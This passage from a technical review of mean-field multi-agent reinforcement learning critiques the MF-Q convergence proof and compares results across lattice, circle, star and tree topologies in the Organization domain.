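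In *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much the lag hurt performance in a simulation of taxi drivers built from New York trip data. They trained an extra network to predict the current mean action, using the true mean actions as labels. When they removed it and had the drivers use the previous step's mean, the system's objective, a weighted sum of the share of requests served and profitability, fell by 17.46 per cent. This result comes from one task and one prediction network, and the loss should be smaller where the mean action changes slowly. Comparing consecutive mean actions in the training logs is an easy way to see how fast it changes.

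### MF-AC and the usual choices

Mean-field actor-critic, or MF-AC, has the same critic but replaces the Boltzmann policy with a second network, the *actor*, which outputs action probabilities directly. The actor's weights $\theta^j$ move in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta^j}\log \pi_{\theta^j}(a^j \mid s)\;Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j),$$

which raises the probability of actions that the critic values highly. Yang and colleagues describe MF-AC as on-policy, meaning that it learns from the actions of the current policy. Their pseudocode nonetheless draws old states from a replay buffer and samples new actions for them.

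In this formula the actor takes only the state as input. An MF-AC agent built this way therefore needs the mean action only during training, when the critic uses it, while an MF-Q agent needs it for every decision, even after training. Some implementations, including the one by Park and colleagues, also give the actor a mean action, so whether a deployed MF-AC agent needs it depends on the implementation.

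If the agent needs a mean action at run time, a simulator can compute it. In the battle game of *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents see only part of the map but know the other agents' last actions. Physical robots would have to broadcast their actions, observe one another or predict the mean. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) objects in particular to the centralised requirement that, when the goal is a Nash equilibrium, each agent must have access to the other agents' policies or to the global mean field.

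The designer also decides whether agents share a network. In the Gaussian Squeeze task, all of Yang and colleagues' MF-Q agents share one Q-network, which receives an encoding of the agent's identity. Their MF-AC agents share a critic but have separate actors. Sharing pools the experience of all agents, which matters when there are hundreds. Without an identity input, two agents that observe the same state and mean action have to behave alike, and agents with neighbourhoods of different sizes have the problem with counts described in the previous section.

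Exploration schedules vary even within the 2018 paper. Its Gaussian Squeeze agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally take a random one. The Ising agents use a Boltzmann policy whose temperature decays exponentially. In the battle game, the exploration rate falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 2,000 rounds.

### The convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to tabular MF-Q, not MF-AC. They prove that in a stochastic game with finitely many states, the Q-values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium if four conditions hold.

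- Agents try every combination of state and actions infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
- Exploration never stops but fades out, so that the policy becomes greedy in the limit. For a Boltzmann policy, the temperature must fall to zero.
- Every stage game during training has a Nash equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point. A *stage game* is the one-shot game in a single state, with the agents' current Q-values as payoffs.
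- The learning rates $\alpha_t$ lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with $\alpha_t = 1/t$.

Typical training runs violate several of these conditions. A constant learning rate violates the last one, the battle game's final exploration rate of 0.05 violates the second, and the Q-function is represented by a neural network rather than a table.

The proof compares MF-Q with *Nash Q-learning*, an earlier method by Hu and Wellman that solves for an equilibrium of the stage game at each step. If $Q_*$ is the equilibrium Q-function, the error that drives each update splits into two parts:

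$$r + \gamma v^{\text{MF}}(s') - Q_* = \big[r + \gamma v^{\text{Nash}}(s') - Q_*\big] + \gamma\big[v^{\text{MF}}(s') - v^{\text{Nash}}(s')\big].$$

Hu and Wellman's result covers the first bracket. The proof must still show that the second vanishes, so that agents responding to a mean action reach the same values as agents that solve for an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues derive this from the condition on stage games, the similarity of the agents and a claim that the Boltzmann policy is a *contraction*, a map that brings any two inputs closer together. Applying such a map repeatedly leads to the same point from any start.

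### Two incompatible temperatures

For agents with two actions, the paper's appendix derives the contraction when the temperature $T$ exceeds $K/2$, where $K$ bounds how much an agent's Q-value can change when it switches actions. But the convergence theorem requires the temperature to fall to zero. Unless $K$ also shrinks to zero, no temperature schedule satisfies both conditions in the long run.

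The conflict is hard to see from the papers' wording. The main text requires a "sufficiently low temperature $\beta$", which means a *high* temperature in the usual sense. The appendix derives the contraction for small $\beta$, but *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* says that it holds for large $\beta$.

A variant of the two-worker game shows why the conflict matters. The population is large and fully connected, each agent earns its average payoff against everyone else, and the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner is 2 instead of 4. If a share $x$ of the others choose *group*, *group* earns $3x$ and *self* earns $2x + (1-x)$, so *group* earns $2x - 1$ more. That difference is never larger than 1, so $K = 1$ and the contraction needs a temperature above 0.5.

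Suppose that the agents have learned these values. At any temperature above 0.5, the share choosing *group* settles at one half from any start, and the average reward is 1.5, compared with a group optimum of 3. At a temperature of 0.25, the share settles at about 98 per cent if it starts above one half and at about 2 per cent if it starts below. As the temperature falls to zero and the agents act almost greedily, the average rewards of these two outcomes approach 3 and 1. In this game, then, the agents reach the same outcome from every start only when they act too randomly to cooperate.

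The contraction proof also varies the wrong quantity, comparing two of an agent's own actions while holding the mean action fixed. It should instead bound how much an agent's policy changes when the mean action changes, because the two depend on each other. The proof's bound is still correct for pairwise rewards with two actions. The advantage of one action over the other changes by at most $2K$ as the share goes from 0 to 1, and the Boltzmann probability changes by at most $1/(4T)$ per unit of advantage. The policy therefore changes by at most $K/(2T)$ times the change in the mean, which is a contraction when $T > K/2$.

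It can fail for other rewards. Suppose that *group* earns 1 more than *self* if over half of the others choose *group*, and 1 less otherwise. $K$ is still 1, and a temperature of 1 is twice the required minimum. But a population in which 73 per cent choose *group* stays at that level, as does one in which 27 per cent do.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

In the condition on stage games, a global optimum is a joint policy under which each player gets her highest reward (*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, 2024). A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which each player would do better if at least one of the others deviated. Most games with mixed interests have neither, and the condition must hold for every set of Q-values that occurs in training, including the arbitrary initial ones.

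The original two-worker game has a saddle point at (*self*, *self*). Each worker earns 1 there, would earn 0 by switching alone, and would earn 4 if only the other switched. If the remaining conditions also held, the theorem would guarantee convergence to this equilibrium rather than the group optimum.

With the lower payoff of 2, the game has both kinds of equilibrium: a global optimum at (*group*, *group*), which gives each worker 3, and a saddle point at (*self*, *self*), which gives each worker 1. The proof treats the two cases as mutually exclusive, and relies on all global optima having the same value and all saddle points having the same value. It therefore doesn't cover a game that has one of each with different values. Nash Q-learning can handle such a game by always selecting the same kind of equilibrium when it solves the stage game, but MF-Q has no step that selects an equilibrium.

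Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stage-game condition is strong and report that their algorithm seemed to converge without it. Subramanian and colleagues, who adapt the proof to several types of agent, also say that the condition isn't needed in practice. These observations show that training often converges, but not that it reaches a Nash equilibrium, or a good one if it does. Even so, the 2019 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists the algorithm's asymptotic convergence as established.

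In *Learning Mean-Field Games*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) measured how far learning algorithms were from equilibrium in a repeated advertising auction. Their score is the average amount an agent could gain by switching to a best response, roughly as a fraction of the best-response value, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. With 20 bidders, MF-Q scored 0.101, compared with 0.220 for independent learners and 0.065 for their own algorithm. MF-Q's error grew with the number of bidders. Part of the error may come from information lost in averaging, because the price is the second-highest bid, which the average bid doesn't determine.

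*Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the name "Mean-field Q-learning" for a different algorithm. Unlike MF-Q, it is designed to find the group optimum, and it does this by solving the planner's problem in mean-field control. Its table has an entry for each combination of a population distribution and a population-wide policy. The paper proves that this table approximates the planner's Q-function, but the proof doesn't apply to MF-Q.

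### Repairs from mean-field games

Research on mean-field games explicitly addresses the same temperature conflict. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) uses a parameter $\lambda$ that works like $\beta$. A small $\lambda$ guarantees a contraction, but a large one brings the Boltzmann equilibrium close to the true equilibrium. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also gives a bound on the complete loop from population to policy and back, which the 2018 appendix lacks. The loop contracts above a temperature that rises with the number of actions and with the sensitivity of the Q-function.

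Guo and colleagues found that greedy policies make the loop unstable. If two actions have equal Q-values, their greedy rule gives each a probability of one half, but a tiny change in either value moves all the probability to one action. In their auction, the greedy version was still fluctuating with 10,000 Q-learning steps per round. To stabilize the loop, they use a Boltzmann policy and, after each round, round the population distribution to the nearest point on a finite grid. Their convergence proof still assumes that the policy and the population respond only weakly to each other.

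Such conditions fail in many games, according to the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022). An alternative, *fictitious play*, slows the feedback by having agents respond to the average of all past population distributions instead of the latest one. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) reports that this stabilises learning, with proofs for a broader class of games, such as *monotone* games, in which crowding makes a choice less attractive. The population of workers above is not monotone, because *group* becomes more attractive as more agents choose it.

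These theorems concern population distributions, so they don't fix the proof for neighbourhood averages, but averaging over time is easy to try in MF-Q. On the 4 × 4 checkerboard, an agent that averages the last two mean actions sees half its neighbours pointing each way and no longer has a reason to switch. *Learning in Mean Field Games* warns that the last policy in such a run generally doesn't produce the averaged distribution and needn't be an equilibrium policy. The same applies to MF-Q, so anyone who deploys the last policy should test that policy itself.

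*Actor-Critic Provably Finds Nash Equilibria of Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2019) proves that actor-critic methods converge in one special case, games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. These games are far simpler than the battle game in which Yang and colleagues tested MF-AC.

### When some agents don't act

MF-Q also requires every agent to act at every step. Besides biasing the mean, filling the gaps with old actions breaks the convergence argument, as Shan Yang points out, because agents no longer respond to a mean that reflects current policies. (Papers on Q-learning also use "asynchronous" for something else. In *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023), it means that the learner updates one state-action pair at a time.)

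Shan Yang's replacement for the mean action is $\mu_t$, the distribution of agents over observations. If $B$ of the $N$ agents act at step $t$, the expected distribution at the next step is

$$\mu_{t+1}(o) = \sum_{o'} \mu_t(o')\Big[\tfrac{B}{N}\sum_a \pi(a\mid o',\mu_t)\,P(o\mid o',a,\mu_t) + \big(1-\tfrac{B}{N}\big)P_0(o\mid o',\mu_t)\Big].$$

Here $P$ describes how agents move when they act, and $P_0$ how they move when they don't. All agents act at once if $B = N$, and they take turns if $B = 1$. The training algorithm, TMF-PG, runs the current policy, records the resulting distributions, and improves the policy as if those distributions were fixed.

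In one experiment, 100 agents choose among five resources worth 0.5 to 1.5, and the reward for a resource falls by the square of the share of agents using it. TMF-PG earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent for every batch size from 1 to 100. A myopic rule that picks the best resource at the moment of choice earned 1.107 when agents took turns, but 0.5 when all 100 chose at once, because they all picked the same resource. The reward formula implies that, with simultaneous choice, the Nash equilibrium gives about 1.109 per agent and the group optimum about 1.170, so TMF-PG scored at or above the equilibrium but below the optimum.

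In a second experiment, agents repeatedly choose servers and wait in queues, and the best server slows down sharply when its queue is too long. With 50 agents, TMF-PG got a reward of 8.29 per agent, against 6.38 for the myopic rule. Its lead shrank to 10 per cent with 150 agents. Neither experiment includes MF-Q with stale actions, so they don't show how much the missing actions would lower its reward.

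The theory is weaker than the experiments. Shan Yang's proofs of a unique equilibrium and of convergence to it require a monotonicity constant $\eta$ larger than $L_V$, the fastest rate at which an agent's value can change with the population distribution. When the distribution moves by a total of $d$, multiply the change in each observation's share by the change in its value and add up the products. By definition, this sum is at least $\eta d^2$. With a discount factor of zero, it is also at most $L_V d^2$, so $\eta$ can't exceed $L_V$ in any one-step game with more than one possible distribution, and no such game meets the condition.

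The distribution $\mu_t$, which summarizes observations instead of actions, also covers a different group, the whole population, and assumes that all agents are interchangeable. Shan Yang leaves networks of neighbours to future work. On a circle or a tree, a designer with idle agents would need the distribution within each neighbourhood, and these results give no guarantee for that case.

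## Results on fully connected, lattice, circle, tree and star topologies

Mean-field learners did well on all three tasks that Yang and colleagues tested in 2018. In one task every agent affects a shared total, and in another only direct neighbours affect an agent's reward. A 2021 experiment by He and colleagues varied only the topology. Learners using a mean action lost between about a ninth and a half of the available reward when each agent averaged only some of the others. Both sets of results are old for this field, and their rankings of rival algorithms are now mainly of historical interest.

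### Gaussian Squeeze

In the Gaussian Squeeze task, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the shared objective peaks when the numbers add up to about 445. Yang and colleagues present the agents as traffic controllers who each send some vehicles onto a main road, which is underused if they send too few and blocked if they send too many. They trained populations of 100, 500 and 1,000 agents and scored each joint policy with exploration switched off.

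MF-Q and MF-AC were compared with four other methods: independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions that have often led to high rewards, and MAAC, whose critic receives every other agent's action separately. With 100 agents, all six methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, only MF-Q and MF-AC found a good allocation, and MF-Q found it faster.

The 100-agent result is not very informative, because random picks almost solve the task at that size. They average 4.5, so 100 agents total about 450, and the expected objective is about 98 per cent of its maximum. Random picks by 500 agents total about 2,250, where the objective is around $10^{-34}$. The larger populations are harder both because hundreds of agents exploring at once create noise, which Yang and colleagues stress, and because random exploration finds almost no reward to learn from.

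With 1,000 agents, they also can't score well by all picking the same number. The objective is zero if they all pick 0 and 0.12 if they all pick 1, which makes the total 1,000, against a maximum of 423. To reach a total of 445, at least 555 agents have to pick 0 while others pick something higher. MF-Q's agents can pick different numbers because their shared network receives each agent's identity.

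MAAC's failure is the most interesting of the four because its critic had more information than MF-Q's: the average can be calculated from the individual actions. The mean action must have helped by making the input smaller and steadier, without losing relevant information, since it still determined the total.

### The Ising model on a lattice

For the Ising model, Yang and colleagues put 400 agents on a 20 × 20 lattice. Each agent chooses a spin $a^j$ of +1 (up) or −1 (down), and its reward is

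$$r^j = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(j)} a^j a^k,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets how strongly neighbours are rewarded for agreeing. Direct neighbours alone affect this reward, and they are also the agents whose actions the learner averages.

The aim was to reproduce the physics of a magnet. At low temperatures most spins line up, and above a transition called the Curie temperature they point in random directions. The *order parameter* measures this:

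$$\xi = \frac{|N_\uparrow - N_\downarrow|}{N}.$$

If 300 of the 400 spins point up and 100 point down, $\xi$ is 0.5. To get the correct values, Yang and colleagues ran a standard Metropolis simulation, which picks a spin at random and always flips it if that lowers the energy. If flipping would raise the energy, the simulation flips the spin with a probability that grows with temperature.

MF-Q's order parameter matched the simulation's almost exactly across the range of temperatures, with the transition near 1.2 in both. The spins aligned at 0.9, formed patches around 1.2 and were disordered at higher temperatures. The Q-values fitted the rewards well at low temperatures but less well near the transition, where an agent's neighbours change direction more often.

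This is a good check that the learning rule works, but it is an easy test of averaging because, as in the 3 × 3 grid game, the mean action loses no relevant information and each agent has only ten Q-values to learn. Once an agent has learned these values, its Boltzmann choice between up and down is very close to one step of a physical simulation.

The agreement also shows how much MF-Q differs from the mean-field approximation in physics. On a square lattice, that approximation puts the transition about 76 per cent too high, so it would have predicted about 2.1 here instead of the simulated 1.2. MF-Q avoids this error because each agent responds to what its own four neighbours actually did rather than to an expected value, so local patches of agreement can form and dissolve as they do in the simulation.

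He and colleagues later wrote that the 2018 tests used either a single neighbourhood or several that were almost isolated. The Ising lattice doesn't fit that description, because its neighbourhoods overlap and a chain of neighbours joins any two spins. A mean-field learner succeeded on this multi-neighbourhood topology.

### The battle game

In the battle game, two armies of 64 identical agents fight on a grid. An agent earns 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one. It loses 0.1 for attacking an empty square, 0.1 for being attacked or killed, and 0.005 for each move. Yang and colleagues trained MF-Q, MF-AC, independent Q-learning and an ordinary actor-critic for 2,000 rounds of self-play each, and then had them fight one another for 2,000 more rounds.

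MF-Q was the strongest of the four methods, clearly beating independent Q-learning. But independent Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions, did far better than MF-AC, which averages them. The choice between Q-learning and actor-critic therefore mattered more here than the use of the mean action. Yang and colleagues suggest that Q-learning benefited from training on shuffled past experience, and perhaps from its tendency to overestimate values. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

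It is hard to draw conclusions about topology from this game. Yang and colleagues don't specify whose actions each soldier averages. They also left out MAAC, because its critic can't handle a population that shrinks as agents die. A win rate only compares one learner with another, and nobody knows the best joint policy for a 64-agent army, so we can't tell from the results how much reward MF-Q missed.

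### The Organization domain

The Organization domain has a known optimum. *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) introduced the domain as a model of a business whose employees both cooperate and compete.

The hidden state is the organisation's financial health, which has five levels from very low to very high. Agents see the volume of orders, which is *meager* when health is very low or low, *several* when it is medium or high, and *many* when it is very high. Each agent also gets a private view of what the others did, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

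At each step an agent chooses *self*, *balance* or *group*. The rewards depend on a base amount $r$ and three constants: $\beta > 1$, $d < \beta$, and $c$ between 0 and 1.

| Action | Individual reward | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| *self* | $\beta r$ | 0 |
| *balance* | $c\,d\,r$ | $(1-c)\,d\,r$ |
| *group* | 0 | $r$ |

With the illustrative values $r = 1$, $\beta = 3$, $d = 2.25$ and $c = 0.5$, *self* gives a total reward of 3, *balance* 2.25 and *group* 1. *Self* is the most profitable choice in the short run, but it can lower financial health, which is the state. Health falls by one level if more agents choose *self* than *group*. It rises by one level if more choose *group*, or by two if every agent does. If the numbers are equal, it does not change. When health is very low, every agent receives a penalty whatever it does.

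There is also a bonus, a fraction $\phi$ of the rewards from the previous step:

$$R^t_{-1} = \phi\Big(\sum_i R_i^{t-1} + R_G^{t-1}\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s individual reward and $R_G$ is the group reward. The bonus makes the current reward depend on the past, so the designers let agents observe the previous reward as well. Without that observation, and without a network that has memory, learners in the 2020 experiments converged to a policy that wasn't optimal.

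In the optimal policy given by He and colleagues, everyone in the population chooses *group* when orders are meager and *self* when there are many. When there are several, the number choosing *group* should exceed the number choosing *self* by exactly one. With 100 agents, this could mean 50 on *group*, 49 on *self* and one on *balance*. If one agent then switches from *group* to *self*, health falls instead of rising. An agent can't tell from a few neighbours whether *group* outnumbers *self* across the population.

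Small versions of the domain show how much depends on this coordination. With two agents, the optimal policy in He and colleagues' 2020 experiments was worth 226.9. Always choosing *balance* was worth 198 (87 per cent of the optimum), and another fixed policy was worth 132 (58 per cent). The table labels this last policy *group*, but the text describes it as *self*. With four agents, independent actor-critic learners failed to find the optimal policy, while learners that predicted one another's actions found it within 30,000 episodes. These predictive learners all chose *group* when health was poor. When health was better, two chose *group*, one *balance* and one *self*, again a margin of one.

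### Two base algorithms and two summaries

In their 2021 experiment, He and colleagues put a mean action into the critics of two actor-critic methods instead of using MF-Q or MF-AC. The two methods differ in how an agent finds out what the others are doing.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) normally gives each agent's critic access to the other agents' policies. When agents can't share policies, each one estimates the others' from the actions it has observed. In IA2C (interactive advantage actor-critic), which never relies on sharing, each agent keeps a set of candidate models of the others, updates its belief in each model from its noisy private observations, and uses these beliefs to predict their actions. In the 2020 two-agent experiments, the predictions were right with high probability in about 88.6 per cent of episodes, although none of the candidate models was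 correct.

When there are dozens of other agents, both methods need a shorter description of their actions. He and colleagues tried two descriptions with each method. The mean-field version uses the mean action of the agent's neighbours. The other uses a *configuration*, a vector that counts how many of all the other agents took each action. For an agent in a population of 100, a configuration might be 40 *self*, 20 *balance* and 39 *group*. If the same agent were on a circle, its two neighbours' mean action might be half *self* and half *group*.

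The two versions therefore differ in how much of the population they cover, as well as in whether they use counts or proportions. The configuration covers the whole population on every topology, while the mean action does so only on the fully connected one. Either difference could cause a gap between them on a circle, and the next section is about separating the two effects.

All runs used a discount factor of 0.9, with learning rates of 0.001 for the actor and 0.005 for the critic.

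### Values on the five topologies

The table gives the value of the policy the learners converged to. The values grow with the number of agents, so they are totals for the population.

| Agents | Configuration, any topology | Mean action: full | Lattice | Circle | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3,180 | 3,180 | 2,820 | 2,700 | 1,740 | 1,620 |
| 40 | 4,710 | 4,710 | 3,840 | 3,960 | 2,520 | 2,400 |
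| 60 | 7,110 | 7,110 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,720 | 3,600 |
| 80 | 9,510 | 9,510 | 7,650 | 7,920 | 4,920 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 11,910 | 11,910 | 9,450 | 9,960 | 6,120 | 6,000 |

He and colleagues report that the configuration learners always reached the optimal policy, so the second column also shows the optimum. The mean-field learners based on MADDPG and IA2C converged to the same policies in every case, so one column per topology covers both. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one base algorithm caused the failures.

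Dividing by the optimum makes the sizes easier to compare.

| Mean action on | 27 agents | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Value per agent, 27 agents | Value per agent, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 117.8 | 119.1 |
| Circle | 84.9% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Lattice | 88.7% | 81.5% | 84.4% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 104.4 | 94.5 |
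| Star | 54.7% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 64.4 | 61.2 |
| Tree | 50.9% | 51.0% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 50.4% | 60.0 | 60.0 |

On the fully connected topology, the mean action worked as well as the configuration at every size, as the earlier analysis of averages predicts for a domain with action anonymity and a fixed number of agents.

On the other four topologies, larger populations didn't help, though one might hope that more agents would make the average more reliable. Learners on the tree earned exactly 60 per agent at every size, while the optimum rose slightly, from 117.8 to 119.1. Their total shortfall was 1,560 with 27 agents and 5,910 with 100. On the star, rewards per agent started a little higher and fell towards the tree's level as the population grew.

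The average number of neighbours predicts these results poorly. The circle has an average degree of 2, and a tree or star of 100 agents, with 99 links, has an average degree of 1.98. Yet the circle earned 99.6 per agent, while the star earned 61.2 and the tree 60. The 10 × 10 lattice has an average degree of 3.6 but earned less than the circle.

He and colleagues attribute the low values on the star and tree to the many neighbourhoods that contain only an agent and its single neighbour. In a star of 100 agents, 99 have such a neighbourhood. The central agent sees everybody's actions but evidently can't coordinate the others by itself.

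Whether the lattice or the circle did better depended on the population size. The lattice was ahead by 120 with 27 agents, the circle was ahead by 120 with 40 agents, and the two tied with 60 agents. The circle was ahead by 270 with 80 agents and by 510 with 100. The shape of the lattice may explain part of this irregularity. Of the five population sizes, only 100 fills a square, so the share of agents on an edge or in a corner doesn't change smoothly with population size. These results don't show that either topology is generally better.

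### Regularities in the values

Some of the columns follow exact formulas, which He and colleagues don't mention. The optimum is $120N - 90$ for the four even populations and $120N - 60$ for 27 agents, the only odd population. The constants may differ because only an odd population can meet the required margin of one without anybody choosing *balance*.

The tree is $60N$ at every size and the star is $60N + 120$. The circle has a stranger pattern. Its value is 300 for every complete group of three agents, plus 60 for each agent left over:

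| Agents | Groups of three | Left over | Formula | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 40 | 13 | 1 | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 80 | 26 | 2 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| 100 | 33 | 1 | 9,960 | 9,960 |

Three is also the number of agents in a circle neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. If the formula for odd populations held for very small ones, the optimum would be 300 for three agents and 60 for one. The circle's value would then be what the population earns if it splits into separate organisations of three that each reach their optimum, and each agent on the tree would earn as much as an organisation of one. This may be a coincidence, because the formula for odd populations comes from a single entry. But it would fit He and colleagues' explanation that the learners coordinate within small neighbourhoods without knowing what happens outside them.

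Every entry in the table is a multiple of 30. Averages of noisy episodes would be unlikely to fit that pattern, so the entries are probably exact values of fixed policies. If so, the difference of 120 between the star and the tree is a real difference between two policies. The table doesn't show how often repeated training would end in those policies.

### Faster training to a worse policy

The mean-field learners converged in 43.35 per cent fewer episodes than the configuration learners, on average across all topologies and population sizes. He and colleagues treat this faster convergence as a trade-off against policy quality. They averaged run times over three runs on an ordinary quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. IA2C was generally faster than MADDPG, and the fully connected and lattice topologies took the longest.

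Using the mean-field approximation to shorten training is worthwhile on the fully connected topology, where the learner reaches the same policy with or without it. On a tree, the mean-field learner converges sooner, but to a policy with half the value of the one learned without the approximation. More episodes may not help, because the learner has already converged.

The problem doesn't show in a training curve either. In their 2020 experiments with four agents, He and colleagues treated a run as converged when the critic's error reached zero. The independent learners met that standard but missed the optimal policy. This can happen because a critic can accurately predict the rewards of a mediocre joint policy. In the 2021 experiment, the shortfall was visible only because the optimum was known.

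### How much weight the comparison can bear

The five-topology comparison uses only one domain, which is unfavourable for small neighbourhoods because every agent's action affects everyone's reward and the optimal policy depends on a margin of one agent in the whole population. In the Ising lattice, by contrast, rewards depend only on direct neighbours, and a mean-field learner did as well as a simulation. The results therefore show that a mean-field learner can fail badly on lattices, circles, trees and stars when the reward depends on agents it doesn't average, but not that these topologies are bad for mean-field learning in general.

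He and colleagues also include no simple baselines in the table, neither independent learners nor fixed policies. In the two-agent version, always choosing *balance* earned 87 per cent of the optimum, while the mean-field learners on the tree and star earned between 50 and 55 per cent. The two versions differ in size and may differ in their reward constants, so one can't transfer the 87 per cent directly. But a population of 100 on a tree might well have done better with a fixed rule than with the policy it learned.

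He and colleagues don't say how many training runs each value is based on, or give any measure of spread. These omissions also matter for the configuration learners, which they say always reached the optimum, whether the base algorithm was MADDPG or IA2C. In their 2020 tests with two agents, however, MADDPG began to miss the optimum in some of its ten runs when about 10 per cent of its private observations were wrong, half the domain's standard rate of 20 per cent. Results for the individual runs would show whether the newer version had overcome this problem.

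The comparison appeared in a preprint. The abstract of the group's later conference paper, He, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability*, focuses on IA2C and on a statistical model that estimates the population's actions from noisy observations. The model becomes more accurate as the number of agents grows. The abstract does not mention topologies or a comparison with mean-field learning.

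*Robust Individualistic Learning in Many-Agent Systems*, also by He, Doshi and Banerjee, tests the Organization domain again with 30 and 100 agents, but only on the fully connected topology. It does report the variation over five runs, and its results qualify the earlier claim about configurations. With 100 agents, the learner from the 2022 paper, which estimates counts, converged to a significantly lower value than a new method, which reached the optimum. (The reported p-value of 0.008 is too small for the signed-rank test that the paper names, which can't give a p-value below 0.03 with five pairs. It matches a rank-sum test in which every run of the new method beat every run of the old one.) All the agents in that experiment shared one neighbourhood, so a learner that has to estimate other agents' actions from noisy observations can miss the optimum even when its summary covers the right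 agents.

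## Finding the cause of the failures: missing agents or the average itself

The mean-field learners may have earned less on the circle, lattice, star and tree because averaging actions destroyed information they needed or because they left out most of the population. Replacing averages with counts would address only the first cause, and enlarging the neighbourhood only the second. The explanation by He and colleagues mixes the two, but their results suggest that the missing agents were the main cause.

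### The pairwise explanation

He and colleagues trace the error to the pairwise factorisation. Everyone's reward depends on whether more agents in the whole organisation choose *group* or *self*, and no single pair of agents determines that. For stars and trees, they also blame the many neighbourhoods of only two agents.

He and colleagues give an example with four workers in a diamond, with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, who act once. No worker is linked to the one opposite. Using values that cover only linked pairs, they find two best joint actions, (*self*, *group*, *group*, *group*) and (*group*, *self*, *self*, *group*), each with a total reward of 12. If each worker instead responds to its neighbours' mean action, they find an equilibrium at (*self*, *group*, *self*, *group*), which also earns 12. But when the group reward depends on all four workers, the best joint action is (*self*,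 *balance*, *group*, *group*), with a total of 13.

The paper's main text gives these totals but not the payoffs behind them, so the payoffs here are a reconstruction. A worker earns 4 for *self*, 1 for *balance* and 0 for *group*. Every worker also gets a bonus of 2 if more workers choose *group* than *self*, 1 if the numbers are equal, and −4 if more choose *self*. The −4 is arbitrary, and any lower number would also work.

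These payoffs reproduce all four published totals. They also give the optimum for each of the five population sizes in the previous section's results table when multiplied by 30, though the reason for this factor is unclear. With 100 agents, for example, 49 choose *self*, one chooses *balance* and 50 choose *group*. The total is $49 \times 4 + 1 + 100 \times 2 = 397$, and $30 \times 397 = 11{,}910$.

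Only the number of workers choosing each action matters, so a short table covers all 81 joint actions of the four workers.

| *Self* | *Balance* | *Group* | Joint actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
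| More *self* than *group* | | | 31 | 0 or less |

The best total is 13, and any arrangement of one *self*, one *balance* and two *group* gives this total. In He and colleagues' 2020 experiments, four learners settled on this mix when the organisation's health was good.

Now suppose that a planner values each linked pair as if it were the whole organisation.

| Pair | Individual rewards | Bonus for both | Value |
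|---|---|---|---|
| *self*, *group* | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| *balance*, *group* | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| *group*, *group* | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *balance*, *balance* | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *self*, *self* | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| *self*, *balance* | 5 | −8 | −3 |

Each worker belongs to two pairs, so half the sum over the four links is an estimate of the total reward. No pair is worth more than 6, so the highest possible estimate is 12. The planner gets this by alternating *self* and *group* around the diamond, where the true reward is also 12. But for (*self*, *balance*, *group*, *group*), the estimate is $(-3+5+4+6)/2 = 6$, less than half of the true 13. The pair of *self* and *balance* is worth −3 on its own because it contains more *self* than *group*, although the organisation as a whole contains more *group* than *self*.

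This calculation doesn't select either of the two joint actions that He and colleagues report, and no other payoffs would single them out. In (*self*, *group*, *group*, *group*), two links join *self* to *group* and two join *group* to *group*. The estimate for this joint action is therefore halfway between the estimates for alternating *self* and *group* and for *group* everywhere, so it can be the best only if all three tie. The published example must contain either an error or a tie that the text doesn't mention. Even so, a planner that adds up the values of linked pairs can miss the optimum.

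### Too few pairs, or only pairs

The diamond restricts the planner to pairs and also leaves out the two pairs at opposite corners. Adding the missing links isolates the effect of the restriction to pairs. Each worker is then in three of the six pairs, so a third of the sum of the pair values estimates the total. The highest estimate is 10, for one *self* and three *group*, which earns 12. The joint action that earns 13 is estimated at only 7.7. Adding up pair values in this way therefore fails even when all the workers are linked to each other.

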